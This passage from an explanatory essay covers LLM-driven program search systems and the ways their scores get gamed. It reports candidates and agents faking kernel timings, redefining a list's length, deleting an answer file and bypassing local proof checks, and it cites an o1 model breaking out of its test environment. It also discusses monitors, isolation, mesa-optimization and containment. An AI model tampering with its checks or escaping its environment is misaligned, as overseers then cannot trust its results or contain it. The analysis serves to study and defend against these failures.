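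Changes to numerical constants were the most common kind of edit, but changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to raise its score. The researchers took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their constants with a standard optimizer, using 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best score of the entire run. The later part of these searches was therefore often an inefficient way to adjust constants. This does not show that the earlier part was unnecessary, because it produced the programs that were tuned.

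In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026), the starting program contributed even more. Sander's system is a single script that repeatedly asks one model, Claude Fable 5.1, to improve the best program so far. For ten circle counts between 101 and 114, it beat the records on Packomania, a website that tracks the best known packings, by 2.4% to 5.4%. The model calls cost $27.72.

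The starting program beat all ten records before the model proposed anything. It tried many random arrangements, improved each with a standard optimizer, and calculated the best radii. The old records were probably weak, since such a simple solver beat them easily. The starting program produced roughly three-quarters of the improvement over those records, and the first five rounds, which cost $4.96, produced nearly all of the rest. The system did not beat the existing records for 26 and 32 circles.

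### Where the breadth comes from

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that the evolutionary loop needs some knowledge of a problem to do better than chance. People supplied much of this knowledge in the search that produced the Lion optimizer, and FunSearch's developers wrote their random edits for a single problem. A language model can generate useful changes to programs for packing, scheduling and Fourier analysis without anyone writing new edits for each one.

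These systems can therefore probably work on many kinds of problems mostly because the language model can. The search loop gets better results from the model by testing its outputs and building on the good ones, and the gains are sometimes large, as on the Heilbronn problem. But a simple loop often does about as well as an elaborate one, while using a weaker model can prevent the system from finding some solutions.

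The kinds of problem that AlphaEvolve solves fit this explanation. Georgiev and colleagues found it best at constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but required a laborious search for the right combination of standard ideas. They thought it unsuitable for problems that need deep new insights. If this limit comes from the model, better models should extend it even with the same search loop.

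People still determine which problems the system can work on, because they have to set up each one. The set-up includes suggesting ways to improve the known results, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours for it, but they were experts. A language model could take over some of this work, including the reformulation that helped so much in Fourier analysis, but people would still have to set the final criterion, as with DuoArchitect.

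## What the exploits have in common and what limits them

People set the final score in all of these systems, and a long search tends to find where that score differs from what they wanted. The table groups false gains from earlier cases by how the score went wrong.

| How the score went wrong | Case | Is blind variation enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky noise | Probe designs that gained less on the final tests than during the search | Yes, any candidate can be lucky |
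| Overfitting to the scored cases | The AutoML-Zero program that stored one teacher's weights | Yes |
| Missing constraint | Creatures that fell over instead of walking | Yes |
| Numerical error or tolerance | Irregular functions whose integrals AlphaEvolve's evaluator got badly wrong | Probably |
| Quirk of a simulator or of hardware | The oscillator that picked up radio waves | Yes |
| Interference with the measurement | The program that redefined the length of a list | Rarely |

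Lucky and overfitted candidates are milder than the rest. They usually do some version of the task, only less well than their scores suggest.

A search can interfere with its measurement without any knowledge of code. GenProg removed the file of correct answers with a random edit, because a single deletion was enough. Redefining a list's length takes several pieces of code, which don't raise the score until all of them are in place. If an exploit needs three specific edits and a random edit has a one-in-1,000 chance of being the right one, getting all three together takes a billion attempts on average. A language model trained on code can write such an exploit in one reply, as with the kernels that hid work from the timer or replaced the timing function.

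### How selection inflates scores

Suppose a search scores 1,000 equally good candidates, and each score includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. The winner is the candidate with the luckiest draw, and its score overstates its quality by about 3.2 points on average. The figure is 2.5 for 100 candidates and 4.4 for 100,000, so the inflation grows slowly as the search gets longer. Scoring every candidate four times and averaging the results halves the inflation. Rescoring only the winner takes far fewer evaluations and gives an unbiased estimate of its quality, but it comes too late to help the search choose a better candidate.

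Real candidates differ in quality. Write a candidate's score as $S=V+X$, where $V$ is its true value and $X$ is an error that averages zero. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normal, with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$, the true value to expect from a candidate with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid S=s]=\mu+\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,(s-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so half of the winner's apparent lead is error. If both standard deviations are one point, the winner among 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6 points above average and is really about 2.3 points above it. The truly best candidate would be 3.2 points above average. The search has therefore still found something good, even though its score is a poor guide to how good.

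Equal variances alone do not give this result, because the shape of the error matters too. Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 hits a loophole worth 100 points and all other scores are exact. This error has almost the same variance as the normal noise above. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent proposals hits the loophole is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

which is about 10% for 1,000 proposals, 63% for 10,000, and more than 99.99% for 100,000. A short search will probably return a legitimate winner whose lead is entirely real. A long one will almost surely return an exploit, and nearly all of its lead will be error.

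Actual proposals are not independent. Once an exploit enters a population, its high score gives it many offspring. Partial credit can also lead a search towards a loophole step by step, as it did with the falling creatures. The true odds may therefore be worse than those the formula gives.

The same arithmetic limits what a trial run can establish. If an engineer inspects 100 candidates and finds no exploits, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 at the same confidence would take about 30,000 candidates with no exploits.

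### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that people have since grouped under his name.

The regressional variant is the lucky noise described above. They model the measure as the goal plus normal noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for the noise. They write that this "cannot be avoided" with any inexact measure, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, since one can correct for it with Bayes' rule. Both seem right, because a correction can't remove the noise but can improve the choice. Suppose the true accuracies of some networks vary around 80% with a standard deviation of two points, and a single training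 run adds noise of the same size. A network that scores 86% in one run has an expected accuracy of 83%. One that averages 85% over four runs has an expected accuracy of 84%, so it is the better choice.

In the extremal variant, very high values of the measure occur in unusual conditions, where its relationship to the goal no longer holds. The measure may be a simplification that works only in the familiar range, or the relationship itself may change. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. Many of the exploits fit this description. For example, a physics simulator that is accurate for walking can be wrong for a limb that twitches hundreds of times a second. *Embedded Agency* points out that such failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning.

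The causal variant includes changing the measure directly, as when a teacher alters students' grades. GenProg did much the same by deleting the answer file.

The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals. The closest example is Ofria's self-copying programs, which stopped copying only while he tested them, although they had no goals. A language model whose goals conflicted with its user's could be a true adversary, but the exploits described so far can all be explained without assuming such a conflict.

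### When extreme selection stops helping

The harm from scoring errors depends heavily on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this mainly for language models trained on a learned reward, but two of their theorems apply to any selection by score. The theorems again assume $S=V+X$ with $V$ and $X$ independent, and describe how the average true value of candidates scoring at least $t$ changes as $t$ rises.

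If the error is heavy-tailed, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

In the limit, the selected candidates are no better than ones picked at random. "Heavy-tailed" here means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge, not because both are fairly large. The theorem also requires extreme true values to be sufficiently rarer than extreme errors.

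The other theorem covers errors whose tails shrink so fast that, as $t$ grows, an error above $t+1$ becomes vanishingly rare compared with one above $t$. Normally distributed errors meet this condition. If true values also have a finite average and no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidates grows without bound. Very large errors are so rare that a candidate with an extreme score most likely combines some error with a high true value.

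These results hold in the limit, and real searches satisfy their assumptions only loosely. For example, a sphere packing can't be infinitely dense, and any finite search space has a largest error. Kwa and colleagues therefore call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it behaves like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters, as the 100-point loophole does in a search of 100,000 proposals.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the error has thin tails and averages zero for every true value, yet selecting for high scores still fails to find candidates with high true values. True values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. Candidates within one point of the average get errors with a standard deviation of two points, and the evaluator scores all the others exactly. Because a true value of 10 is far rarer than a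 large error, a score of 10 almost always belongs to a middling candidate, and raising the score required for selection further does not help.

In program searches, the score often most overrates candidates with no true value, such as a repaired program that outputs nothing. Selecting for the score can then do harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization of the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it makes things worse. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure determines which form occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence.

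Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, which is roughly why CUDA-L1 clipped its rewards. A cap helps less in a search that keeps the top scorers, because an exploit at the cap ties with the best legitimate candidates and can still become a parent.

### What each remedy can catch

| Remedy | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Lucky noise and overfitting | Flaws that the new test shares with the old one |
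| Exact arithmetic | Rounding errors and loose tolerances | A score that measures the wrong thing |
| Restricted search space | Whole classes of invalid candidates | Bad candidates that are still valid |
| Isolated evaluator | Tampering with files, timers and records | Weaknesses in the score itself |
| Review by a second model | Suspicious code, especially if it resembles known exploits | A share of everything, which the search then favours |
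| Formal proof | Any violation of the theorem, on any input | Whatever the theorem leaves out |

A held-out test takes little effort and handles the most common problems, but it becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a researcher compares 20 equally good finalists on it and reports the best, the test has become part of the search, and its noise inflates the result by 1.9 standard deviations. A held-out test also can't reveal its own flaws. GenProg's sorting program, which always returned an empty list, would have passed any number of new tests that checked only whether the output was in order.

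An evaluator can use exact arithmetic when the answer is a mathematical object that a computer can represent exactly, such as AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication methods. A GPU kernel has to use rounded numbers for speed, so its evaluator must allow some error, and the designer has to choose how much.

Restricting the search space prevents exploits instead of detecting them. If one program in 10,000 had been able to cheat, a FunSearch run of two million programs would have produced about 200 exploits, but none could, because the skeleton could build only valid sets. However, a restricted search can't find good solutions outside the restriction. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, for example, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) explain that automatic optimizers for quantum circuits usually allow only rewrites known to preserve what a circuit computes,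 which limits them to variations on an existing design. The researchers instead let language models propose new circuits and had an independent evaluator check them. In seven of eight tasks, the new circuits used fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation, than the best published ones. In the eighth, the search found a new architecture.

Isolation means running the evaluator where the candidate can't reach it. This would have prevented the deletion of the answer file, but it doesn't stop a candidate from returning a misleading object, as the program with the redefined list did.

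A second model can check code for problems that nobody listed in advance, and AlphaEvolve's critique agent used one to look for weaknesses before a run began. But the reviewer's error rate matters more as the search gets longer. Suppose again that one proposal in 10,000 is an exploit, and that the reviewer catches 95% of exploits. The chance that at least one gets through is about 39% in a search of 100,000 proposals and over 99% in a search of a million.

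### Quantum programs with proofs

Formal proof is most useful where programs are hardest to test, and quantum computing is an extreme case. Describing the state of $n$ qubits, a quantum computer's units of data, generally takes $2^n$ numbers, so an ordinary computer can't test most programs for thousands of qubits by running them. No existing quantum computer is large and reliable enough to run them either. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which teams of Gemini 4 agents write quantum programs along with proofs in Lean, the language that AlphaProof used for the Kakeya proof.

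Researchers first write a specification, a Lean file that states two theorems. One is that the program performs the required computation, and the other limits its cost. The file leaves the program, the cost and the proofs blank for the agents to fill in.

The correctness theorem has three parts: a condition $\Theta$ that holds before the program runs, the program $P$, and a condition $\Psi$ that has to hold afterwards. In ordinary computing, one proves such a theorem by working backwards. If a program adds 1 to $x$ and $x$ has to be at least 10 at the end, $x$ has to be at least 9 at the start. A quantum state can satisfy a condition to any degree between 0 and 1, so the theorem becomes an inequality,

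$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\models\Theta]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[P(\Delta)\models\Psi]\quad\text{for every initial state }\Delta$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\Delta\models\Theta]$ is the degree to which state $\Delta$ satisfies $\Theta$. The words "for every" are what no set of tests can supply.

The agents could change any file in their workspace, so they could have weakened the theorem, altered a definition or added a convenient axiom. A separate verifier rechecked each submission in a clean environment. It accepted a program only if every statement and definition matched the frozen specification, the proof had no gaps and used only Lean's three standard axioms, and the theorem gave the cost the agents claimed. Some candidates had bypassed the local checks, and others relied on inaccurate cost estimates.

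For most of the problems, the quantity to minimize was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which take a lot of resources to run on error-corrected machines.

| Problem | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the arcsine function | over $1.08\times10^{8}$ | $3.70\times10^{5}$ | over 290× |
| How fusion fuel slows an alpha particle | $5.42\times10^{15}$ | $4.59\times10^{14}$ | 11.8× |
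| Motion of electrons and nuclei in a light-sensitive molecule | $4.98\times10^{15}$ | $6.06\times10^{14}$ | 8.22× |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | $1.09\times10^{12}$ | $4.37\times10^{11}$ | 2.49× |

A fifth problem was to search a list with several queries at once, and the programs needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries than the best published methods.

The largest gain, for arcsine, depended least on formal proof. An ordinary computer can simulate arcsine circuits that use only a restricted set of gates. The agents searched these first, checking each one in seconds, and reduced the cost to $4.15\times10^5$. Formal proof then allowed them to use other gates, which reduced the cost by a further 11%. The arcsine gain was also measured against a construction from 2018. The comparisons for the molecule and the enzyme are more convincing, because Shirobokov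 and colleagues updated those two baselines with later improvements from the literature. For the enzyme, this roughly halved both the baseline cost and the reported gain. The fusion baseline comes directly from a 2024 paper, without such updates.

Proof also made it safer for the teams to share work, because a program entered their common wiki only after the verifier had rechecked it. In the three scientific problems, ideas from other teams accounted for an average of 39% of the cost reduction after sharing began. Sakana's archive of kernels, by contrast, could pass on exploits that its evaluator had marked as correct.

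### What the theorem leaves out

A proof can establish that a program meets its specification for every input, so any remaining exploit must come from a flaw in the specification. For example, one could prove that GenProg's empty-list program always returns a sorted list, but the program would still be useless. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

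In one such loophole, the agents exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, which lowered the count without improving the circuit. The proof was valid, so the verifier accepted it. Researchers and agent teams noticed such loopholes, and the researchers rewrote the specifications.

The biggest legitimate saving in the fusion problem also came from what the specification left out. At most two electrons can occupy the same point in space, and the specification required correct results only for states that obey this rule. The agents' program gives the right interaction for up to two electrons at a point but isn't designed to handle three or more. This cut the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step needed 1.42 times as many T gates. The researchers had excluded the impossible states deliberately. If they had excluded some possible states by mistake, the same kind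 of shortcut would have been an exploit, and its proof would have been equally valid.

A specification can also be too strict. To match the earlier work, the researchers required correct results for every state of the light-sensitive molecule, including physically impossible ones, which ruled out savings of this kind.

People also have to judge whether the equations describe the real fuel or molecule well enough, and whether the resource measure suits the machine. A different measure would suit hardware that runs many T gates in parallel. The choice of measure matters less for the three scientific programs, which use fewer qubits and fewer T gates than their baselines.

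Reading a specification is far less work than reading a proof. In *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report that AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof for the core protections of the messaging service Signal. That is too much to check by eye, so a computer checks the proof and people review the statements and definitions. In *Lean-QuantumAlg*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured the remaining work for nine quantum algorithms. Once people have audited the shared framework, they need to review less than 1% of the source code that each algorithm imports. Reviewing that small share still takes expertise, because an error in it can make the rest irrelevant.

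The alternative is to describe the task in ordinary language and let a program score the results, as Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) explains for the circuits by Gu and colleagues. Their approach takes advantage of another kind of omission. If a task permits a small error rate, a circuit can leave out parts that only rare inputs need. Leaving them out is good engineering if the user can tolerate the errors, but it is an exploit if the error limit was a careless guess.

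Many of the goals in earlier cases can't be verified by proof. A company can't prove that next month's sales will match its forecast, and nobody has a formal definition of a good coding agent. Searches with such goals still depend on held-out data and on people who look at what the winning program does.

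## Whether these systems count as narrow

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) presents generality as AlphaEvolve's real strength. Georgiev and colleagues, who tried the system on 67 problems, write that it is not a general-purpose solver even within mathematics, because it mainly suits problems that involve finding a complicated object with good measurable properties. These statements are compatible because the same loop can serve many fields even if problems have to take a particular form.

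The table rates five kinds of breadth separately for each case. A procedure is broad if it would work on an unrelated problem given a new evaluator and a new kind of candidate. Proposals are broad if they draw on knowledge of many subjects, and a search space is broad if it contains solutions to many unrelated problems. An objective is broad if it covers many kinds of task, and a product is broad if people can use it for many kinds of task.

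| Case | Procedure | Proposals | Search space | Objective | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved circuits and creatures | Broad | Narrow | Medium | Narrow | Narrow |
| Neural architecture search before language models | Broad | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Medium |
| AutoML-Zero and Lion | Broad | Narrow | Medium | Medium | Broad |
| FunSearch | Medium | Broad | Medium | Narrow | Narrow |
| AlphaEvolve in mathematics | Broad | Broad | Broad | Narrow to medium | Narrow |
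| AlphaEvolve in infrastructure | Broad | Broad | Medium | Medium | Narrow |
| GPU kernel optimizers | Broad | Broad | Medium | Narrow | Narrow |
| AI components: probes | Broad | Broad | Medium | Narrow | Narrow |
| AI components: coding agents | Medium | Broad | Broad | Medium | Broad |

Some of these ratings are debatable. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine gets only "medium" for its procedure because its candidates have to be able to edit code. But the overall pattern doesn't depend on the debatable ratings. No procedure is rated narrow and no objective is rated broad, so all these systems are general if judged by procedure and fairly narrow if judged by objective.

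A search system that uses a general-purpose model to propose candidates can still produce a narrow result. AlphaEvolve used Gemini and produced an arrangement of 593 spheres, whereas AutoML-Zero produced something broader, a learning algorithm, from random edits. The breadth of the objective predicts the breadth of the result better, but imperfectly. Google scored its scheduling formula on many different workloads, yet the formula only ranks machines.

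### The argument that they are narrow

In a 2018 talk, Drexler described AI systems as performing services, which means doing roughly what someone wants with bounded time and resources. He described AI research as a collection of relatively narrow technical tasks that people can automate one at a time.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that optimizing an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. Designing a translation system on given machines within an acceptable time requires no open-ended activity in the world, and neither does designing the system that designs it. Adding another level of search therefore does not by itself widen the task. Drexler also distinguishes a learning system from what it produces. In Zoph and Le's architecture search, rewards trained the controller, but the networks it designed only classified images or predicted words.

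Applied to search systems, the argument has four steps:

1. The score depends only on how well a candidate does one task.
2. Selection favours nothing but a higher score.
3. The product therefore has only the abilities that the task needs.
4. Nothing in the run rewards an effect on anything outside the task.

Drexler supports the claim about abilities by arguing that if an optimizer penalizes computation, it will remove abilities that a task does not need, because they use computation. He writes that optimized components will have no spare computation for thinking about unrelated goals such as world domination.

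### Scores that depend on the surroundings

An evaluator's score depends on more than the candidate. It is really a function of two things,

$$s=E(c,w)$$

where $c$ is the candidate and $w$ is everything else that affects the measurement, such as files, timers, software libraries and the temperature of the room. If $w$ is fixed and the same for every candidate, the only way to raise $s$ is to change $c$. The objective is then as narrow as the user intended, though it may still measure the wrong thing.

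Layzell's evolved radio relied on $w$ but did not change it, since the waves came from nearby computers. The kernels that replaced the timing function did change $w$. GenProg also changed $w$ when it deleted the answer file, which changed the scores of the whole population. A search whose only task was to repair a program therefore had a lasting effect on something other than the candidate.

A score can be a single number and still depend on much of what happens in the world. Drexler's own list of dangers includes a learning system with full access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. Such a system could bet on a fall in prices and then cause one by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

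Ordinary business objectives can have a milder version of this problem. If a shop scores its forecasts on past sales, the forecasts can't change those sales. But if it scores them on next month's sales and also uses them to order stock, a forecast that is too low could come true because the shop ordered too little to sell more.

How narrow an objective is therefore depends on how much of $w$ a candidate can influence. If an evaluator copies a sphere packing into a plain list and checks it with exact arithmetic, the packing can influence almost none of $w$. A GPU kernel that runs in the same process as its timer can influence much more, even though "make this multiplication faster" sounds equally narrow.

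### Abilities that nobody selected

In most of these systems, selection by definition favours only a higher score, but a winning candidate can still contain parts that did not raise its score. In the search that found Lion, for example, most of the code in late programs did nothing, and selection had not removed it.

A language model can leave behind working code that has no effect on the score, whereas the leftovers of random edits rarely do anything. Suppose that one in 20 proposals contains a particular feature of this kind, such as a routine that logs its inputs. If the search draws proposals independently and keeps the best, the winner has a one-in-20 chance of containing the feature, however many proposals the search draws. The chance is higher if later programs inherit the feature and edits seldom remove it.

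The reported examples, such as the comments about "Holographic Attention" in the evolved probes, are harmless. But a score can't reveal a harmful feature that doesn't affect it.

Drexler expected systems to reliably lack abilities far from their tasks. For example, a vision system would be unable to prove theorems. He also pointed out that a system can't use information it never received. These limits applied well to random edits of a chip's configuration, but not to the language model in AlphaEvolve, which can also write poems and explain tax law.

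His reply is that broad knowledge is safe if the task is narrow enough, as it is in translation. Like a translation system, AlphaEvolve's language model only turns one text into another. But a person reads a translation, whereas a computer runs the program the model writes, so the model's knowledge can affect anything the program can reach. Knowing how to define a new type in Python is irrelevant to packing spheres, but it let one program fake the length of a list.

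The reply can still work if the program runs in an isolated environment, but the task is then narrow because of that isolation rather than because the language model lacks some ability.

### Tasks that need breadth

Even with an isolated evaluator and random proposals, a search can produce something broad if the task requires it. The program that AutoML-Zero found with 100 teachers had only the abilities that the task needed, as the argument predicts, but these included the ability to learn.

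The evolved coding agents are broad for a different reason. The search could not change their language model and gained nothing by saving computation, so Drexler's argument about computational efficiency did not apply to them.

Other cases fit his prediction better than his reasoning would suggest. FunSearch's packing rules did badly on other item sizes, some optimizers got worse on large tasks as their scores on the small task rose, and some kernels lost part of their speed advantage on new input shapes. None of these evaluators penalized abilities the task didn't require, but the programs still specialized because doing so raised their scores.

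The cases suggest that optimization removes an ability when the search can remove it and doing so improves the score. One could test this on coding agents by penalizing them for the computation they use and letting the search switch to a smaller language model. If Drexler is right, the agents should lose abilities that the benchmark does not require.

He did not expect every service to be narrow. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a restatement that takes language models into account, he treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. He also concedes in the 2019 report that no sharp line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that services might interact to produce unintended agent-like behaviour. A coding agent is close to that line because a single product can do many of the development tasks that he imagined dividing among separate services.

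### What has kept the runs contained

Someone who thinks these systems are narrow can answer that the exploits were minor. Programs faked speedups, redefined lists and deleted an answer file, and nearly all of these effects stayed inside the test setup. One exception was GenProg's flood of emails, which reached Amazon's cloud service. The emails were an accident that the search did not reward, since they did not raise any program's score. A bounded objective does not protect against accidents unless it penalizes them, which is why Drexler wanted objectives to penalize effects outside the task.

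Systems built from language models may be less reliably contained. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model was working as an agent, not proposing candidates for a search, but the evolved coding agents also consist of a similar model and a scaffold that lets it run commands.

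Another reply is that these systems often produce readable code, which people can inspect before using. This helps more with Google's scheduling formula than with FunSearch's Weibull packing rule. The programs from AlphaEvolve's search mode are also hard to interpret, though people can still study the mathematical objects they find. Reading a coding agent's scaffold shows which tools the language model can use, but not how it will use them.

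The most important reply to the concern that a narrow goal can lead to an enormous subgoal is that each run ends. Drexler recalls the AI researcher Marvin Minsky raising this concern in a conversation around 1990. Minsky's example was a machine that had to play the best possible game of chess, which might convert everything it could reach into chess-playing hardware. Drexler answers that such subgoals are useful only to a system whose goals extend into the indefinite future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is given, so acquiring more hardware would be wasted effort.

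A sphere-packing score is more like Minsky's chess than like translation, because it contains no deadline and more computation could always lead to a better packing. The person who sets the budget imposes the limit. In AlphaEvolve, each evaluation has a fixed time limit, so a run's processor time for evaluation grows in proportion to its calls to the language model, and the user can stop making calls. The language model writes each program in reply to a single prompt and is not rewarded for obtaining a longer run.

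This is good protection for systems with that design. It would be weaker if a long-running agent directed the search and could request more computing power, because more computing power would help the agent reach a higher score.

A run's effects also continue after it ends. Google uses AlphaEvolve's kernel to train later versions of Gemini, and CUDA-L1's training changed the weights of a model that people could reuse. A user who gets a good result tends to start another run.

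### Programs that search

A different objection is that a search for programs can find a program that is itself a search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues analyse this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This definition depends on how the system works, not on what it achieves. The person who designed a bottle cap was an optimizer, but the cap is not, because it does not search for anything, however well it keeps water in the bottle.

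When one optimizer produces another, Hubinger and colleagues call the outer one the base optimizer and the inner one a mesa-optimizer. The two can have different objectives. In their example, training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things. Both objectives earn the same reward until the agent enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

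In AlphaEvolve's search mode, one search literally produces another, and this is harmless. The two searches can also have different objectives. For matrix multiplication, the evaluator gave higher scores to methods with fewer multiplications, while the evolved programs minimized a numerical error plus penalties for large or non-integer values. The difference does no harm because the evaluator checks the final method, and the program that found it can then be discarded.

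Hubinger and colleagues would probably call this meta-optimization, the term they use when the task itself is to optimize, as in search mode. They reserve "mesa-optimization" for cases where a system ends up searching because that helps with some other task.

The coding agents come closer to the worrying case, in which a system produced by one search runs its own search with a different objective. The Darwin Gödel Machine's evaluator measured only solved programming tasks, but later agents made several attempts at each task and used a language model to choose the best. This search appeared because it raised the score. It selects the attempt that the language model rates highest, whereas the benchmark's objective is to pass hidden tests. A user's own project may have no hidden tests, in which case the agent has only the language model's rating to go on. People can read the code for this search,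 but a search inside a neural network's weights would be much harder to detect.

Hubinger and colleagues also offer a simple model of when inner search pays. Let $P$ be the total optimization power of the outer search in bits, $N$ the number of different situations that the product must handle, and $x$ the optimization power that the product applies in each situation. Finding a product with that ability costs $f(x)$ bits. The outer search spreads its remaining power over the $N$ situations, so the best choice is

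$$x^*=\arg\max_x\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right]$$

If $P=100$ and $f(x)=x^2$, then with one situation the best $x$ is only 0.5, and inner search raises the total from 100 bits to 100.25. With 100 situations, using all 100 bits to tune the product directly provides one bit per situation, while using them all on inner search provides ten.

This resembles what happened in AutoML-Zero, where programs stored the teacher's weights when there was one teacher but learned from examples when there were 100. The comparison is inexact because the designers had already given every program a Learn function and access to the correct labels. The model also assumes that each situation requires a completely different solution, which is rarely true.

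Some design choices affect how likely inner search is. Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short programs to encourage it, since a rule for finding answers can be shorter than a list of them. They expect a penalty on running time to discourage it. Search mode has no such penalty within its time limit. However, if a product does search, a time penalty may favour one that pursues a substitute for the real objective that is faster to compute.

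People can also write the inner search themselves and let the outer search supply only the inner search's objective. FunSearch does almost exactly this, since people write the greedy skeleton and the outer search evolves the priority function.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest keeping tasks restricted, and cite Drexler's proposed collection of services as one way to do this. Coding benchmarks encourage the opposite, because a single agent must handle many different projects to score well.

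### The pressure towards agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, distinguishes tool AIs, which answer questions and leave people to act on the answers, from agent AIs, which act by themselves. It argues that tool AIs will lose out even if they are safer.

Part of the argument is economic. Suppose a search project takes ten hours, five for the computer and five for the people who write the evaluator and inspect the results. Making the computer ten times faster cuts the total to 5.5 hours, and even an infinitely fast computer would only cut it to five. After the first speedup, most of the possible time savings come from removing the people, whose work includes looking for exploits. Some of this work is already being automated. An assistant drafts evaluators for AlphaEvolve's users, and a second agent looks for weaknesses in them.

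Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because choosing actions helps a system learn. A network can choose which part of an image to examine and which examples to train on, and an automated search can choose the network's architecture. He counts all of these as agency. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

By this definition every search system is to some extent an agent, because it chooses what to try next. But choosing the next network to train has little effect outside the run, unlike sending an email. The advantages Branwen describes for architecture search come from choices inside the run, so they do not show that a search needs to act in the outside world. Drexler similarly describes agents as possible products of automated AI research but not necessary parts of it. The language models that made these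 searches far broader also did much of their learning by predicting existing text, without acting on anything.

The argument that an agent does at least as well as a tool is also weaker when the measure is imperfect. Giving a system more possible actions can't lower the best score it could reach, but some of the added actions may exploit flaws in the measure. In the Berkeley studies, exploits became more frequent when the language model could rewrite a whole file instead of only marked sections.

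Even so, the proposal mechanism has become more agent-like, as Branwen predicted. FunSearch's language model filled in the body of one function, while the system that found verified quantum programs used teams of agents that could change any file in their workspace. Georgiev and colleagues would like AlphaEvolve to choose its own settings and adapt its search strategy during a run, which they describe as a step towards greater autonomy. A separate verifier kept the quantum system's objective narrow. This arrangement lets the proposal mechanism become more agent-like without controlling the score, but someone has to spend resources on the checking and resist the temptation to skip it.

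### The choice of objective

A narrow objective can also be a harmful one. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that reversing the toxicity objective of a system for designing medicines made it hazardous. This kind of misuse depends on the breadth of the procedure rather than the objective, because a broad procedure lets one user's safe tool serve another user's purpose. Drexler lists help for people who intend harm among the risks that remain under his proposal. Bounding the task does not remove that risk, because those people would choose the task.
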